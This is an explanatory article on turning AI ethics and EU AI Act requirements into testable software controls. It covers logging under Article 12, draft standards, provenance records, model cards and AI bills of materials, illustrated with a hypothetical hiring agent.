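# Implementing ethical and governance requirements in AI development frameworks

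## What AI development frameworks are and what governance asks of them

An AI development framework is a software library or toolkit that programmers use to train AI models or build applications on top of them. Examples include PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, and LangGraph, a toolkit for building assistants that look things up and send messages. Governments and expert groups have been writing requirements for AI systems: people should be able to oversee them, outsiders should be able to audit them, and the systems should treat people fairly and protect their data. Much of the work of turning these requirements into working software can happen inside development frameworks.

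The word "framework" can be confusing here because policy specialists also use it for documents. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is guidance on how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI. It contains no code, and a company can follow it with any software. Programmers can use a software framework such as PyTorch without reading the NIST guidance.

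### Training libraries, lifecycle tools and agent frameworks

Model-training libraries perform the calculations of machine learning. A developer who uses PyTorch or TensorFlow describes a network as a series of layers, feeds it examples and compares its outputs with the right answers. The library calculates how much each of the network's internal numbers (its weights) contributed to the error, then adjusts them slightly to reduce it. Repeating this many times produces a trained model. All the data that shapes the model passes through this code, so it is a natural place for protections for training data, such as a limit on how much one person's record can change the weights.

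Teams often train dozens of versions of a model with different data and settings, and months later they may not remember which one they deployed or why. Lifecycle tools such as MLflow store the settings, test scores and output files of each training run. They also keep a register of model versions, so a team can trace the model in use back to the run that produced it.

Agent frameworks are the newest of the three. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and a program carries them out, and an agent framework supplies the software around the model. Examples include LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and the Microsoft Agent Framework. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 open-source agent frameworks on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also traces LangGraph's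 origin to a weakness in its predecessor, LangChain, which linked components in chains that handled loops poorly.

Wang and colleagues studied 1,575 agent projects and 8,710 developer discussions and concluded that most developers now combine several frameworks with different functions. This makes it harder to govern an agent from one place. If an assistant runs its workflow on one framework and its document search on another, the first framework's records will not automatically cover the search.

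### How an agent works, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent framework to build a hiring assistant that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and emails them. The assistant handles 10,000 applications a month, and each takes 12 recorded steps, for a total of 120,000 steps a month. A step is one output from the model or one action by the program.

Suppose application number 4,117 comes in. The framework assembles a prompt, which is the text that goes into the language model. The prompt contains the company's instructions, the task (assess this application) and a list of available tools, each with a short description. The hiring assistant's tools might be "open a CV", "look up the vacancy", "save a score" and "send an email". This time the model returns a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that requests an action from the surrounding program, in this case opening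 the CV for application 4,117. The framework matches the request to a piece of ordinary code, runs it, adds the CV to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The next output might be a tool call to look up the vacancy, and a later one might be a call to save a score. The loop continues until the model returns an output with no tool call, or until the agent reaches a limit that the developer has set.

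In Wang and colleagues' sample, 25.6% of the difficulties that developers reported were problems with ending a task, such as endless loops. Another 14% were problems with tools, such as permission errors.

The model only produces text, and a program acts on that text by, for example, opening a file or sending an email. When the model's output requests a rejection email, ordinary code runs before the email is sent. That code can log the request, block it, or hold it until a recruiter has reviewed it. This is the main reason people who want to govern agents are interested in the frameworks.

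An agent's execution path, the ordered sequence of steps it takes on one task, depends on what the model returns at each step, so nobody writes it out in advance. An agent can therefore take different steps for two applicants with similar CVs. A developer can work out what a conventional program did with a particular application by reading the code, but needs a record of the steps to work out what an agent did.

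### The seven requirements

What should such a system live up to? In Europe the usual starting point is a list from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text in April 2019. As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarise it, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and meets seven requirements:

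1. **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and keep proper control over the system.
2. **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. **Privacy and data governance:** the system respects privacy, and its operators look after the quality of the data and control access to it.
4. **Transparency:** people can trace and understand decisions, know that they are dealing with an AI, and know its limits.
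5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, regardless of disability.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and is environmentally friendly.
7. **Accountability:** someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

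Robustness, privacy and transparency are the easiest requirements to implement in code. Software can run tests before every release, deny access to a database, delete a CV after a set period and keep a log, a time-ordered record of what the running system did. These are all engineering tasks, though none is easy to do well.

Oversight, fairness and accountability each depend partly on software and partly on people. A framework can pause the hiring assistant before it sends a rejection, but oversight also requires a recruiter who has the time and authority to disagree with the ranking. A library can calculate how often the assistant shortlists women and men, but people have to decide how large a gap is acceptable and whether that is the right comparison. Auditability, which means that an independent person can check a system and its history against stated criteria, depends heavily on records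 that software can keep. The expert group placed it under accountability, alongside redress, which for a wrongly rejected applicant requires a staffed office that can reverse the decision.

Societal and environmental well-being is almost entirely a matter for organisations. A library could measure the electricity a training run uses, but whether a company should automate its hiring at all is a question for its management, staff and perhaps legislators.

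Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that the expert group's guidelines recommend both technical and non-technical methods. The technical methods include system architecture, explanation methods, testing and quality indicators. The non-technical methods include regulation, certification, codes of conduct, education, consultation with the people affected and diverse design teams.

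Researchers at SE-ML, a project on software engineering for machine learning, analysed the guidelines and found that they specify no actions for those who build AI systems. The researchers then extracted 14 working practices from the academic and practitioner literature to cover the seven requirements. The expert group had also tried to bring the guidelines closer to practice by testing an assessment list with volunteers during 2019 and releasing a final version, called ALTAI, in July 2020. Developers and deployers can use ALTAI to assess themselves, but it is still a checklist, and its value depends on how honestly and knowledgeably they fill it in.

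The gap remained six years after the guidelines. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) calls the translation into concrete requirements "challenging" and proposes a method for it. The paper illustrates the method with an AI hiring platform, and the sample requirements vary in how much they help a programmer. One requires a plain-language explanation with each of the model's decisions, which gives a programmer a starting point. Another assigns tasks to people, with a legal expert validating the documents and the human resources department defining the ranking logic. A third reads, in full, "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements", which gives a programmer about as much guidance as the seven requirements did.

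### High-risk systems and the AI Act's timetable

The 2019 guidelines are voluntary, but the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are legal but subject to heavy obligations. The main requirement for limited-risk systems is disclosure that they are AI, and the Act sets no rules for systems with minimal or no risk.

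A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo an outside assessment under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as education, credit scoring and employment, including recruitment. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as its example of a high-risk employment tool.

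For high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements overlap with much of the expert group's list, with the notable exception of societal and environmental well-being.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. Others fall on the deployer, a person or organisation that uses the system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. The company in the example built the hiring assistant and uses it for its own vacancies, so it is both. Publishing an open-source framework does not by itself make the volunteers who maintain it providers or deployers, though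 Article 25 has rules for suppliers of components.

The company could avoid the high-risk class if its system qualified for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers Annex III systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the Commission's examples of exempt work: classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations. An assistant that only filed incoming CVs under the right vacancy might qualify. The case for exempting one that ranks applicants is much weaker because, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission treats tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk where those scores are the primary input to the decision. The exemption also does not apply to systems that profile people, and scoring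 individuals on their CVs closely resembles profiling.

According to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. A provider that relies on the exemption from high-risk status must write an assessment explaining why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why the system does no profiling (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026).

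All of this commentary is based on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The wording may change, but the final version seems unlikely to exclude a tool that ranks job applicants from the high-risk category.

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent information page, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products, and reports that most guidance still describes the old text.

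| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Most other provisions | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
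| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Official bodies disagree about when lawmakers adopted the amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which carries the authentic text, dates the Parliament's position to 16 June, the Council's decision to 29 June and the signing to 8 July. It published the regulation on 24 July, and the regulation entered into force three days later.

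Under the new dates, if the company in the example puts the hiring assistant into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) This exemption may not last for an agent, because frameworks and models change quickly. Wang and colleagues found version problems in more than 23% of projects. A company that replaced the model behind its rankings would struggle to argue that the design was still the same.

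## Turning a requirement into something that can be tested

The requirement "respect privacy" is too broad to test directly, so people have to rewrite it several times, in narrower terms each time, before anyone can check the hiring assistant against it. The usual order is principle, legal duty, system requirement, technical specification, acceptance test and evidence. Different people make the decisions at each stage, and each rewriting loses some of the original meaning.

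### Six stages, with rejected CVs as the example

The principle of privacy covers what the company collects about applicants, who sees it, and how long the company keeps it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns the last of these into a legal duty by allowing an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. Other legal duties cover collection and access, but none covers some privacy concerns, such as people's discomfort at having software read their career history.

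The company then has to say what the duty means for its own system. Its lawyers and human resources staff might agree on this requirement: "The assistant deletes a rejected applicant's CV six months after the vacancy closes." The law calls for a judgement about what is necessary, and the company has replaced that judgement with its own figure of six months for every applicant and every job.

To write the technical specification, developers have to know everywhere a CV is stored. Besides the original file, there is the text that the agent framework copied into the conversation with the model, and a search index may hold another copy. The specification might be a nightly job that deletes all three. If the developers forget the conversation history, the job will work as specified, but the company will still be keeping CVs past the six-month limit. The lawyers who chose that limit may never read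 the specification, so they are unlikely to notice.

An acceptance test is a check that a system must pass before the company puts it into use. Here, a tester submits a fictional CV with an invented surname, rejects it, moves the test system's clock forward by six months and a day, and searches for the surname. The system fails if the search finds it. The test can miss copies in places the tester doesn't know to search.

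Compliance staff decide what evidence to keep, normally the result, the date, the software version and the name of the person who ran the test. An auditor who reads the file a year later will see that one fictional CV disappeared from three places on one day, which is decent evidence that deletion works but fairly weak evidence that the system protects privacy.

### AMDiRE and the links between documents

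By the time a tester is searching for an invented surname, the team may have forgotten why the limit is six months. Requirements engineers, the software engineers who work out and write down what a system must do, deal with this by linking the documents to one another. The method Villamizar and colleagues proposed in 2025 builds on AMDiRE (artefact model for domain-independent requirements engineering), a 2015 model in which an artefact is a document with a fixed structure.

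AMDiRE has three main artefacts. The context specification covers why the system is needed, its goals and its stakeholders. The requirements specification describes what the system must do and how well, and the system specification describes how it will do it. A role model assigns responsibility for each document, and a process model sets milestones for writing and approving it. In the CV example, the GDPR duty would go into the context specification, the six-month limit into the requirements specification and the nightly job into the system specification. Links between these entries would let a developer who wanted to change the job trace it to the duty, and let a lawyer find the code affected by a change in the law.

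AMDiRE's designers intended it for conventional, predictable software, so Villamizar and colleagues combine it with PerSpecML, a method for systems that use machine learning. PerSpecML is essentially a structured checklist of 60 concerns attached to 28 tasks, grouped into five perspectives: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. For each task, the team records in the AMDiRE documents which concerns it raises and for whom. In the paper's example of an imaginary hiring platform, training the language model raises concerns about fairness and bias for the data scientists, while checking legal compliance raises concerns for lawyers and regulators, including traceability.

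The example also shows how unfinished the method is. Its list of concerns includes fairness and traceability, but the sample documents have no entry for either. None of the sample entries belongs to the requirements specification, which is where a figure such as six months would go. The entry for robustness, "The system architecture shall performance under input perturbations", is missing a verb and has no threshold. The example ends with the specifications and includes no tests or evidence.

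The paper is presented as a short vision paper and reports no validation. The remaining work it lists is to build a supporting tool, refine the links between concerns and documents, and check those links in case studies with industry. Linking the documents is a sensible idea, but there is no evidence yet that this way of doing it helps a team build a fairer or more auditable system.

### Article 12, from the law to a failing test

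Logging suits this kind of step-by-step translation better than most requirements do, because anyone with access can see whether a record exists. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It has no list of events for a system like the hiring assistant. What it does have is three purposes that the records must serve:

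1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
2. helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which means tracking how the system performs once it is in use;
3. letting the deployer monitor the system's operation.

Of the expert group's transparency requirement, Article 12 covers only the tracing of decisions, not the understanding. (Article 86 separately gives some people the right to an explanation of a decision that affected them.)

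Standards committees have taken on the task of working out which kinds of events serve the three purposes. The draft European standard on logging for the Act is *prEN 18229-1* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, two organisations that write European technical standards. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If a recruiter approves an email and the assistant never sends it, that counts as an event. A programmer could easily miss it, because no code runs when the email isn't sent.

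The same draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the logs, a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating in line with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition is narrow enough that a log could meet it without helping a rejected applicant understand why they scored 41 out of 100.

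The draft groups events into five categories, two of which concern hazardous situations. The table below uses these categories. The draft sets requirements for how a provider determines the exact events to log, so the examples and fields in the table are ones the example company might choose.

| Purpose in Article 12 | Event category in prEN 18229-1 | Example from the hiring assistant | Fields this event needs |
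|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risk | Events for analysing hazardous situations (two categories) | The assistant scores a CV after failing to open its second page | Error code, severity, number of retries, score |
| Identifying substantial modification | Events indicating a potential substantial modification | The company replaces the model behind the assistant | Old and new model versions |
| Post-market monitoring | Events for post-market monitoring | The assistant saves a score | Score, vacancy, version of the company's instructions |
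| Monitoring by the deployer | Events that help the deployer to monitor operation | A recruiter overturns a rejection | Recruiter's ID, old decision, new decision |

The draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, whether physical, psychological, societal or economic, so a recruitment ranking that discriminates against an applicant can count as a hazardous situation.

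Some fields belong in every entry. For the hiring assistant these could be the time, the application number, the step number, the component that acted (the model or a named tool), the software version, the model version and the result. With 120,000 steps a month, seven fields make 840,000 values, far too many for anyone to check by eye. A short program can do it before each release:

```python
REQUIRED = ["time", "application", "step", "component",
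            "software_version", "model_version", "result"]

def test_log_is_complete():
    log = run_with_scripted_model("fictional_application")
    assert len(log) == 12
    for number, entry in enumerate(log, start=1):
        for field in REQUIRED:
            assert entry.get(field) not in (None, ""), field
        assert entry["step"] == number
```

The second line of the test runs the assistant on a fictional application. The test replaces the language model with a script that always returns the same outputs, so the execution path is the same on every run. Each `assert` fails the test if its condition is false. The test therefore fails if the log does not have exactly 12 entries, if the entries are out of order, or if any of the seven fields is missing or empty. To check the test itself, a developer can delete the model version from the logging code and confirm that the test fails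 and names that field.

The test checks only whether a value is present, not whether it is correct. Logging code that writes "latest" as the model version on every line will pass, and nobody will be able to tell from the log which model scored application 4,117. A second check could compare the logged version with the one the model's supplier reports.

Even then, the test covers only part of the draft's definition. To check whether the log gives a "sufficient account", the company could give the 12 entries to someone outside the team and ask them to describe what the assistant did. This is a good acceptance test, but a person has to decide whether the description is good enough, because neither the law nor the standard sets a numerical threshold for "sufficient".

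The evidence for Article 12 would then be the results of these tests for each release, the versions of the software, model and tests, and the name of whoever approved the release. How the company stores and protects the logs is a separate problem.

### Two logging standards, neither finished

The draft European standard relies on an international one. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) is the European version of a draft from ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, and covers how to engineer logs for AI systems anywhere in the world. It sorts logging triggers into three groups: those from operation, including software errors and unusual inputs; those from automated monitoring, including signs of bias or of a model drifting from its earlier behaviour; and those from human oversight, which are manual interventions and audits.

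According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, the standard also requires logs to capture details of errors, the system's attempts to recover from them, and context such as time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. An annex offers a sample data structure, but the standard imposes no fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and produce logs that no single program can read.

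ISO/IEC 24970 covers how to build a logging system and what an entry should contain, and prEN 18229-1 connects this to the three purposes of Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this arrangement to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice. An annex to the European standard maps its clauses to the Act. This mapping matters because a harmonised European technical standard gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. If the Journal cites prEN 18229-1, a company that follows it can expect an authority to presume that its logging meets Article 12. A company may still comply without following the standard, but it has to show this itself.

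No company can yet use that presumption for logging. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. The enquiry opened on 28 May 2026, and ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), a listing from Serbia's standards institute, gives 27 July as its closing date. In the same month, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both documents as still under development, along with the European drafts on risk management, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets and cybersecurity.

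According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, EN 18286, had reached the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it sets out how an organisation that provides AI systems should define, run and maintain a quality management system. The standard can help the company organise its testing, but it does not specify which fields belong in the hiring assistant's log.

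Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, about three months later. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 lists a publication date of 30 May 2027. If citation again takes about three months, the presumption of conformity for logging would become available around the start of September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin for recruitment systems. Any company that waits for the final text before designing its logs will have little time to finish them.

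The first edition may also have known faults. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that an AI standard could skip its formal vote after a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary, and says the committee will deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. Developers also cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, according to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft. It therefore seems wise for a company to build its logs from the current drafts and keep the list of required fields easy to change.

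### Dignity and "meaningful" oversight

Logging is close to the easiest kind of requirement to test. "The assistant must respect the human dignity of applicants" is much harder. The company can write useful tests related to dignity, such as checking that no rejection email contains an insult, that every email names a person the applicant can contact, and that the assistant never comments on an applicant's appearance. But an assistant could pass all of them and still reject someone four seconds after they applied, without any human having read the application. People would disagree about whether that is an affront to dignity.

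Adding a test for the four seconds would not help much, because the next violation of dignity will be something else. A specification lists conditions in advance, but people often recognise a violation of dignity only when they see it. They also disagree about what counts as one, so two honest testers could judge the same email differently.

"Meaningful" human oversight, a common gloss on what Article 14 of the Act requires, has a different problem. A company can measure plenty of things, such as how long a recruiter looks at each case and how often they overrule the assistant, but these measurements stop being informative once they become targets. If the company requires recruiters to overrule 5% of rankings, they can meet the target by overruling every twentieth one. If it requires three minutes per application, 10,000 applications a month will take 500 hours, the work of roughly three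 full-time recruiters. Even then, a screen left open for three minutes looks the same in the log as careful reading.

In such cases a company can still specify a process for making the judgement. It could require a named person with the authority to stop a release to read 50 randomly chosen rejections each month, write down any they find degrading, and explain what the company will do about them. A test can check that the review took place and that the reviewer had that authority. Whether the reviewer judged well remains a matter of opinion, but other people can see who made the judgement and read the reasons.

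### Value choices inside a specification

Critics of formal specification worry that it makes moral and political choices look like technical ones. The traceability levels in CEN-CENELEC's draft are an example. The provider has to answer a series of questions about each hazardous situation it has identified, including whether the associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Someone who missed out on a job because software misread their CV might not call the harm irreversible if they had other offers, but probably would if they lost their visa as a result. The provider will pick one answer, and a developer will enter a number of months in a settings file, where it will look like any other setting.

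The same thing happens on a larger scale when standards committees, which are private bodies, write rules that will carry legal weight. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) deals with a complaint about this from the NGO Corporate Europe Observatory. According to correspondence the Ombudsman published, the group had asked the Commission which organisations the experts on the AI committee worked for, and requested agendas and minutes from one of the committee's working groups. It had also commissioned a legal paper arguing that standard-setting must follow the EU's rule-of-law principles, especially on transparency and participation.

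The reply to the critics is that vague principles hide value choices far better than specifications do. A company that promises to "respect privacy" has committed itself to nothing in particular, so nobody can show that it broke the promise. If it writes "six months" instead, critics can ask why it isn't three, and an auditor can check whether the company keeps to it. On this view, the company makes a value choice either way, and writing it down lets others dispute it.

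The reply seems right about specifications that people can read. A rejected applicant will not see the settings file, and would have to buy the draft standard to find out which question the company had answered on their behalf. On the larger issue, the Ombudsman found no maladministration in a decision of 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that the standards get a meaningful review before the Commission approves them, but also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, the Commission's original request already called for measures to help small companies and civil society take part. However, a group with no staff to send gains little from an invitation to a technical committee.

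A company can reduce its own part of the problem with little effort by recording, next to each number in a specification, who chose it, what the alternatives were and why they were rejected. AMDiRE's context specification would be a natural place for this record. If the company also publishes it, applicants can take part in the debate over these choices.

### When a passed test stops counting

Suppose the company adopts Villamizar and colleagues' sample requirement for plain-language explanations. Testers run 300 fictional applications through the assistant, read the explanations and find nothing wrong. Even on the day of the test, the assistant could have a failure rate too low for 300 tests to reveal reliably. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate consistent with the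 clean result at the usual 95% confidence level, which is about 3/*n*. For 300 tests that is 1%, or up to 100 bad explanations among the company's 10,000 applications a month. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 fictional applications, three times the assistant's monthly workload.

When the supplier retires the model, or the company switches to a cheaper one, the 300 explanations become evidence about a system the company no longer uses. The new model may be better in general but worse at explanations, and the testers have to run the applications again to find out.

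The logging test has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The test uses a script in place of the language model, so it will keep passing however the real model changes. If the new model starts to request two tools in a single output and the logging code records only the first, the log will have gaps but the test will still pass. A company therefore needs to run at least some tests with the live model and repeat them whenever the model version changes. An auditor can compare the model version in each log entry with the version in the test report. If the two differ, the report does not cover that application.

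The Act's definition of a substantial modification gives providers a reason to plan for model replacements. It covers changes after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. A provider is therefore in a better position if that assessment describes how it will replace the model and which tests the replacement must pass first, though the plan doesn't excuse a failed test.

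A test that is right in one country can also be wrong in another. US federal rules require employers covered by anti-discrimination law to keep application forms for at least a year. If the company opens an office in Chicago, the deletion test with the invented surname will still pass after six months and a day, but a pass will mean that the company is breaking the law there. Setting a separate retention period for each location fixes this fairly easily.

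Other conflicts concern which data the company may use. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, with results by sex and by race or ethnicity. EU data protection law prohibits processing data about ethnic origin unless an exception applies, and many European employers never collect it. The company therefore needs separate specifications of "check the assistant for bias" for the two places, each with its own test. The log must also include a field for the jurisdiction whose rules the assistant applied to each applicant.

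## Recording how a model or agent was built

An auditor can use a test report only if they know which system the testers ran. For the hiring assistant, the auditor needs to know which language model, instructions, tools and code the company was using on a given day, and how the company made the parts it built itself. This information belongs in a provenance record, which lists the data, code, settings and people that produced a model or other artefact.

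Suppose the company has trained one model itself, a small matching model in PyTorch that estimates how well a CV fits a vacancy. The "look up the vacancy" tool returns this estimate with the job description. The language model that scores the applicants comes from an outside supplier.

To reconstruct how the company built the matching model, an auditor needs the exact training data, the code, the settings and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers for random choices such as the order of the training examples. They also need the evaluation results and the name of whoever approved the model for use.

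### What MLflow records automatically

A developer can switch on automatic logging in the lifecycle tool MLflow with one line of code, but what MLflow captures depends on the training library. With PyTorch, automatic logging works only for models trained through PyTorch Lightning, an add-on that runs the training loop, so a team that wrote its own loop has to add the logging itself.

| Record | Captured automatically with PyTorch Lightning | What a person has to add |
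|---|---|---|
| Data version | Not on MLflow's list for Lightning | The dataset, after which MLflow computes a fingerprint of it |
| Code | Identifier of the last saved version in Git, and the name of the file that started the run | Any changes not yet saved to Git |
| Settings | Training parameters the developer set explicitly, the optimiser's name and the learning rate | Settings left at their defaults |
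| Random seeds | Not on the list | The seeds |
| Evaluation results | Training and validation loss, average test accuracy | Other measures, such as results by sex |
| Approvals | No field for them | Approver's name, date and reasons |

If default settings aren't recorded and a new release of the library changes one, runs from before and after the change can have identical records despite using different settings. The record will also be inaccurate if the developer ran code with uncommitted changes, because the Git identifier points to the last commit rather than the code that ran. MLflow has a separate version-tracking feature for AI applications that flags uncommitted changes.

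Automated pipelines can also produce something that looks like an approval. Celepija, Lepri and Kazhamiakin's *Towards a structured AI development lifecycle for reusable AI products* divides the lifecycle into 15 operations and lists the inputs and outputs of each. The "model validation" operation takes an evaluation report and a set of criteria and returns true or false, which determines whether the model can be deployed. An auditor who finds "true" in the record knows that the model met the criteria, but still needs to know who chose them and whether anyone read the report.

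### Hashes and lineage graphs

A file name such as "applications_final.csv" is a poor way to identify training data, because someone can change the file and keep the name. A content hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents, is much better. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor can check whether a file is the one recorded by recalculating its hash and comparing it with the hash in the record.

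A lineage graph links these fingerprints, connecting the training data to the training run, the run to the model, and the model to each release of the assistant that used it. An auditor can follow the links backwards from a release to the data. If the company discovers that 300 CVs in the training data had the wrong hiring outcome attached, it can follow the links forwards to every affected model and release.

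However, the data may no longer exist. The company deletes rejected applicants' CVs after six months, and it also has to remove them from any training data that contains them. The recorded hash will then no longer match any file the company holds. MLflow can store a dataset's structure and summary statistics next to its hash, so the auditor would at least have a description of the data. Keeping the CVs for longer would need its own justification under the GDPR.

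### Model cards and datasheets

Hashes identify the data and the model, but people have to write down what the data contains and what the model is suitable for. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on those that come with electronic components. A datasheet explains why someone collected the data, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should or shouldn't use it for. An overlapping group led by Margaret Mitchell then introduced model cards, which cover a model's details, intended uses, evaluation conditions and limitations.

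*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, but their quality and structure were highly uneven. The gaps tend to be in the parts that matter most for governance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how people can make sense of the model's outputs.

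Model cards are left incomplete partly because nobody makes developers complete them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. A company that wants complete cards could refuse to release a model until someone has filled in the required sections, though this only ensures that the sections contain text. The company should also put the model's hash on the card so that readers can tell which version it describes.

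### Bills of materials for AI

Most model cards are largely prose, so a company with 40 models can't easily search them for every model trained on a particular dataset. An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, such as models, datasets, software libraries and licences, in a form that programs can read. It extends the software bills of materials that companies already use to find out, for example, which of their products contain a library with a security flaw.

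The two main formats for AI bills of materials are CycloneDX and SPDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how SPDX 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, added profiles for AI and datasets. The AI profile has fields for a model's identifiers, versions and licences, its architecture, its training data and configuration, and its known limitations and risks. CycloneDX also has AI fields, and developers can add their own. For example, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds a field for the SHA-256 hash of the model file, which links the bill of materials to a particular copy of the model.

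The fields in an AI bill of materials are often empty. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool from the software security organisation OWASP to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. This score overstates how much was documented, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that every bill contained, such as the name and version of the format. Only 39.35% of the bills named a dataset, 16.74% gave technical limitations and 9.76% had a safety risk assessment. Almost all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful.

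Some of the gaps probably arose because the generator missed information that publishers had provided. None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for intended use, yet *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards. One of them, the card for the image model Stable Diffusion v1.4, has a section on intended use. The study by Erfan and colleagues is therefore better evidence of what programs can currently extract than of what publishers have written.

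A program that works from a published card can't recover what the publisher left out, so it makes more sense to create the bill of materials during development. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) describes a tool that builds SPDX bills on top of MLflow. The tool uses both language models and fixed rules, and an auditor would want to know which entries came from a language model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces a signed bill while the model is training. The paper also explains that few teams use these bills because many developers have never heard of them, updating them takes manual work, and the competing formats are sometimes incompatible.

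### What a valid signature proves

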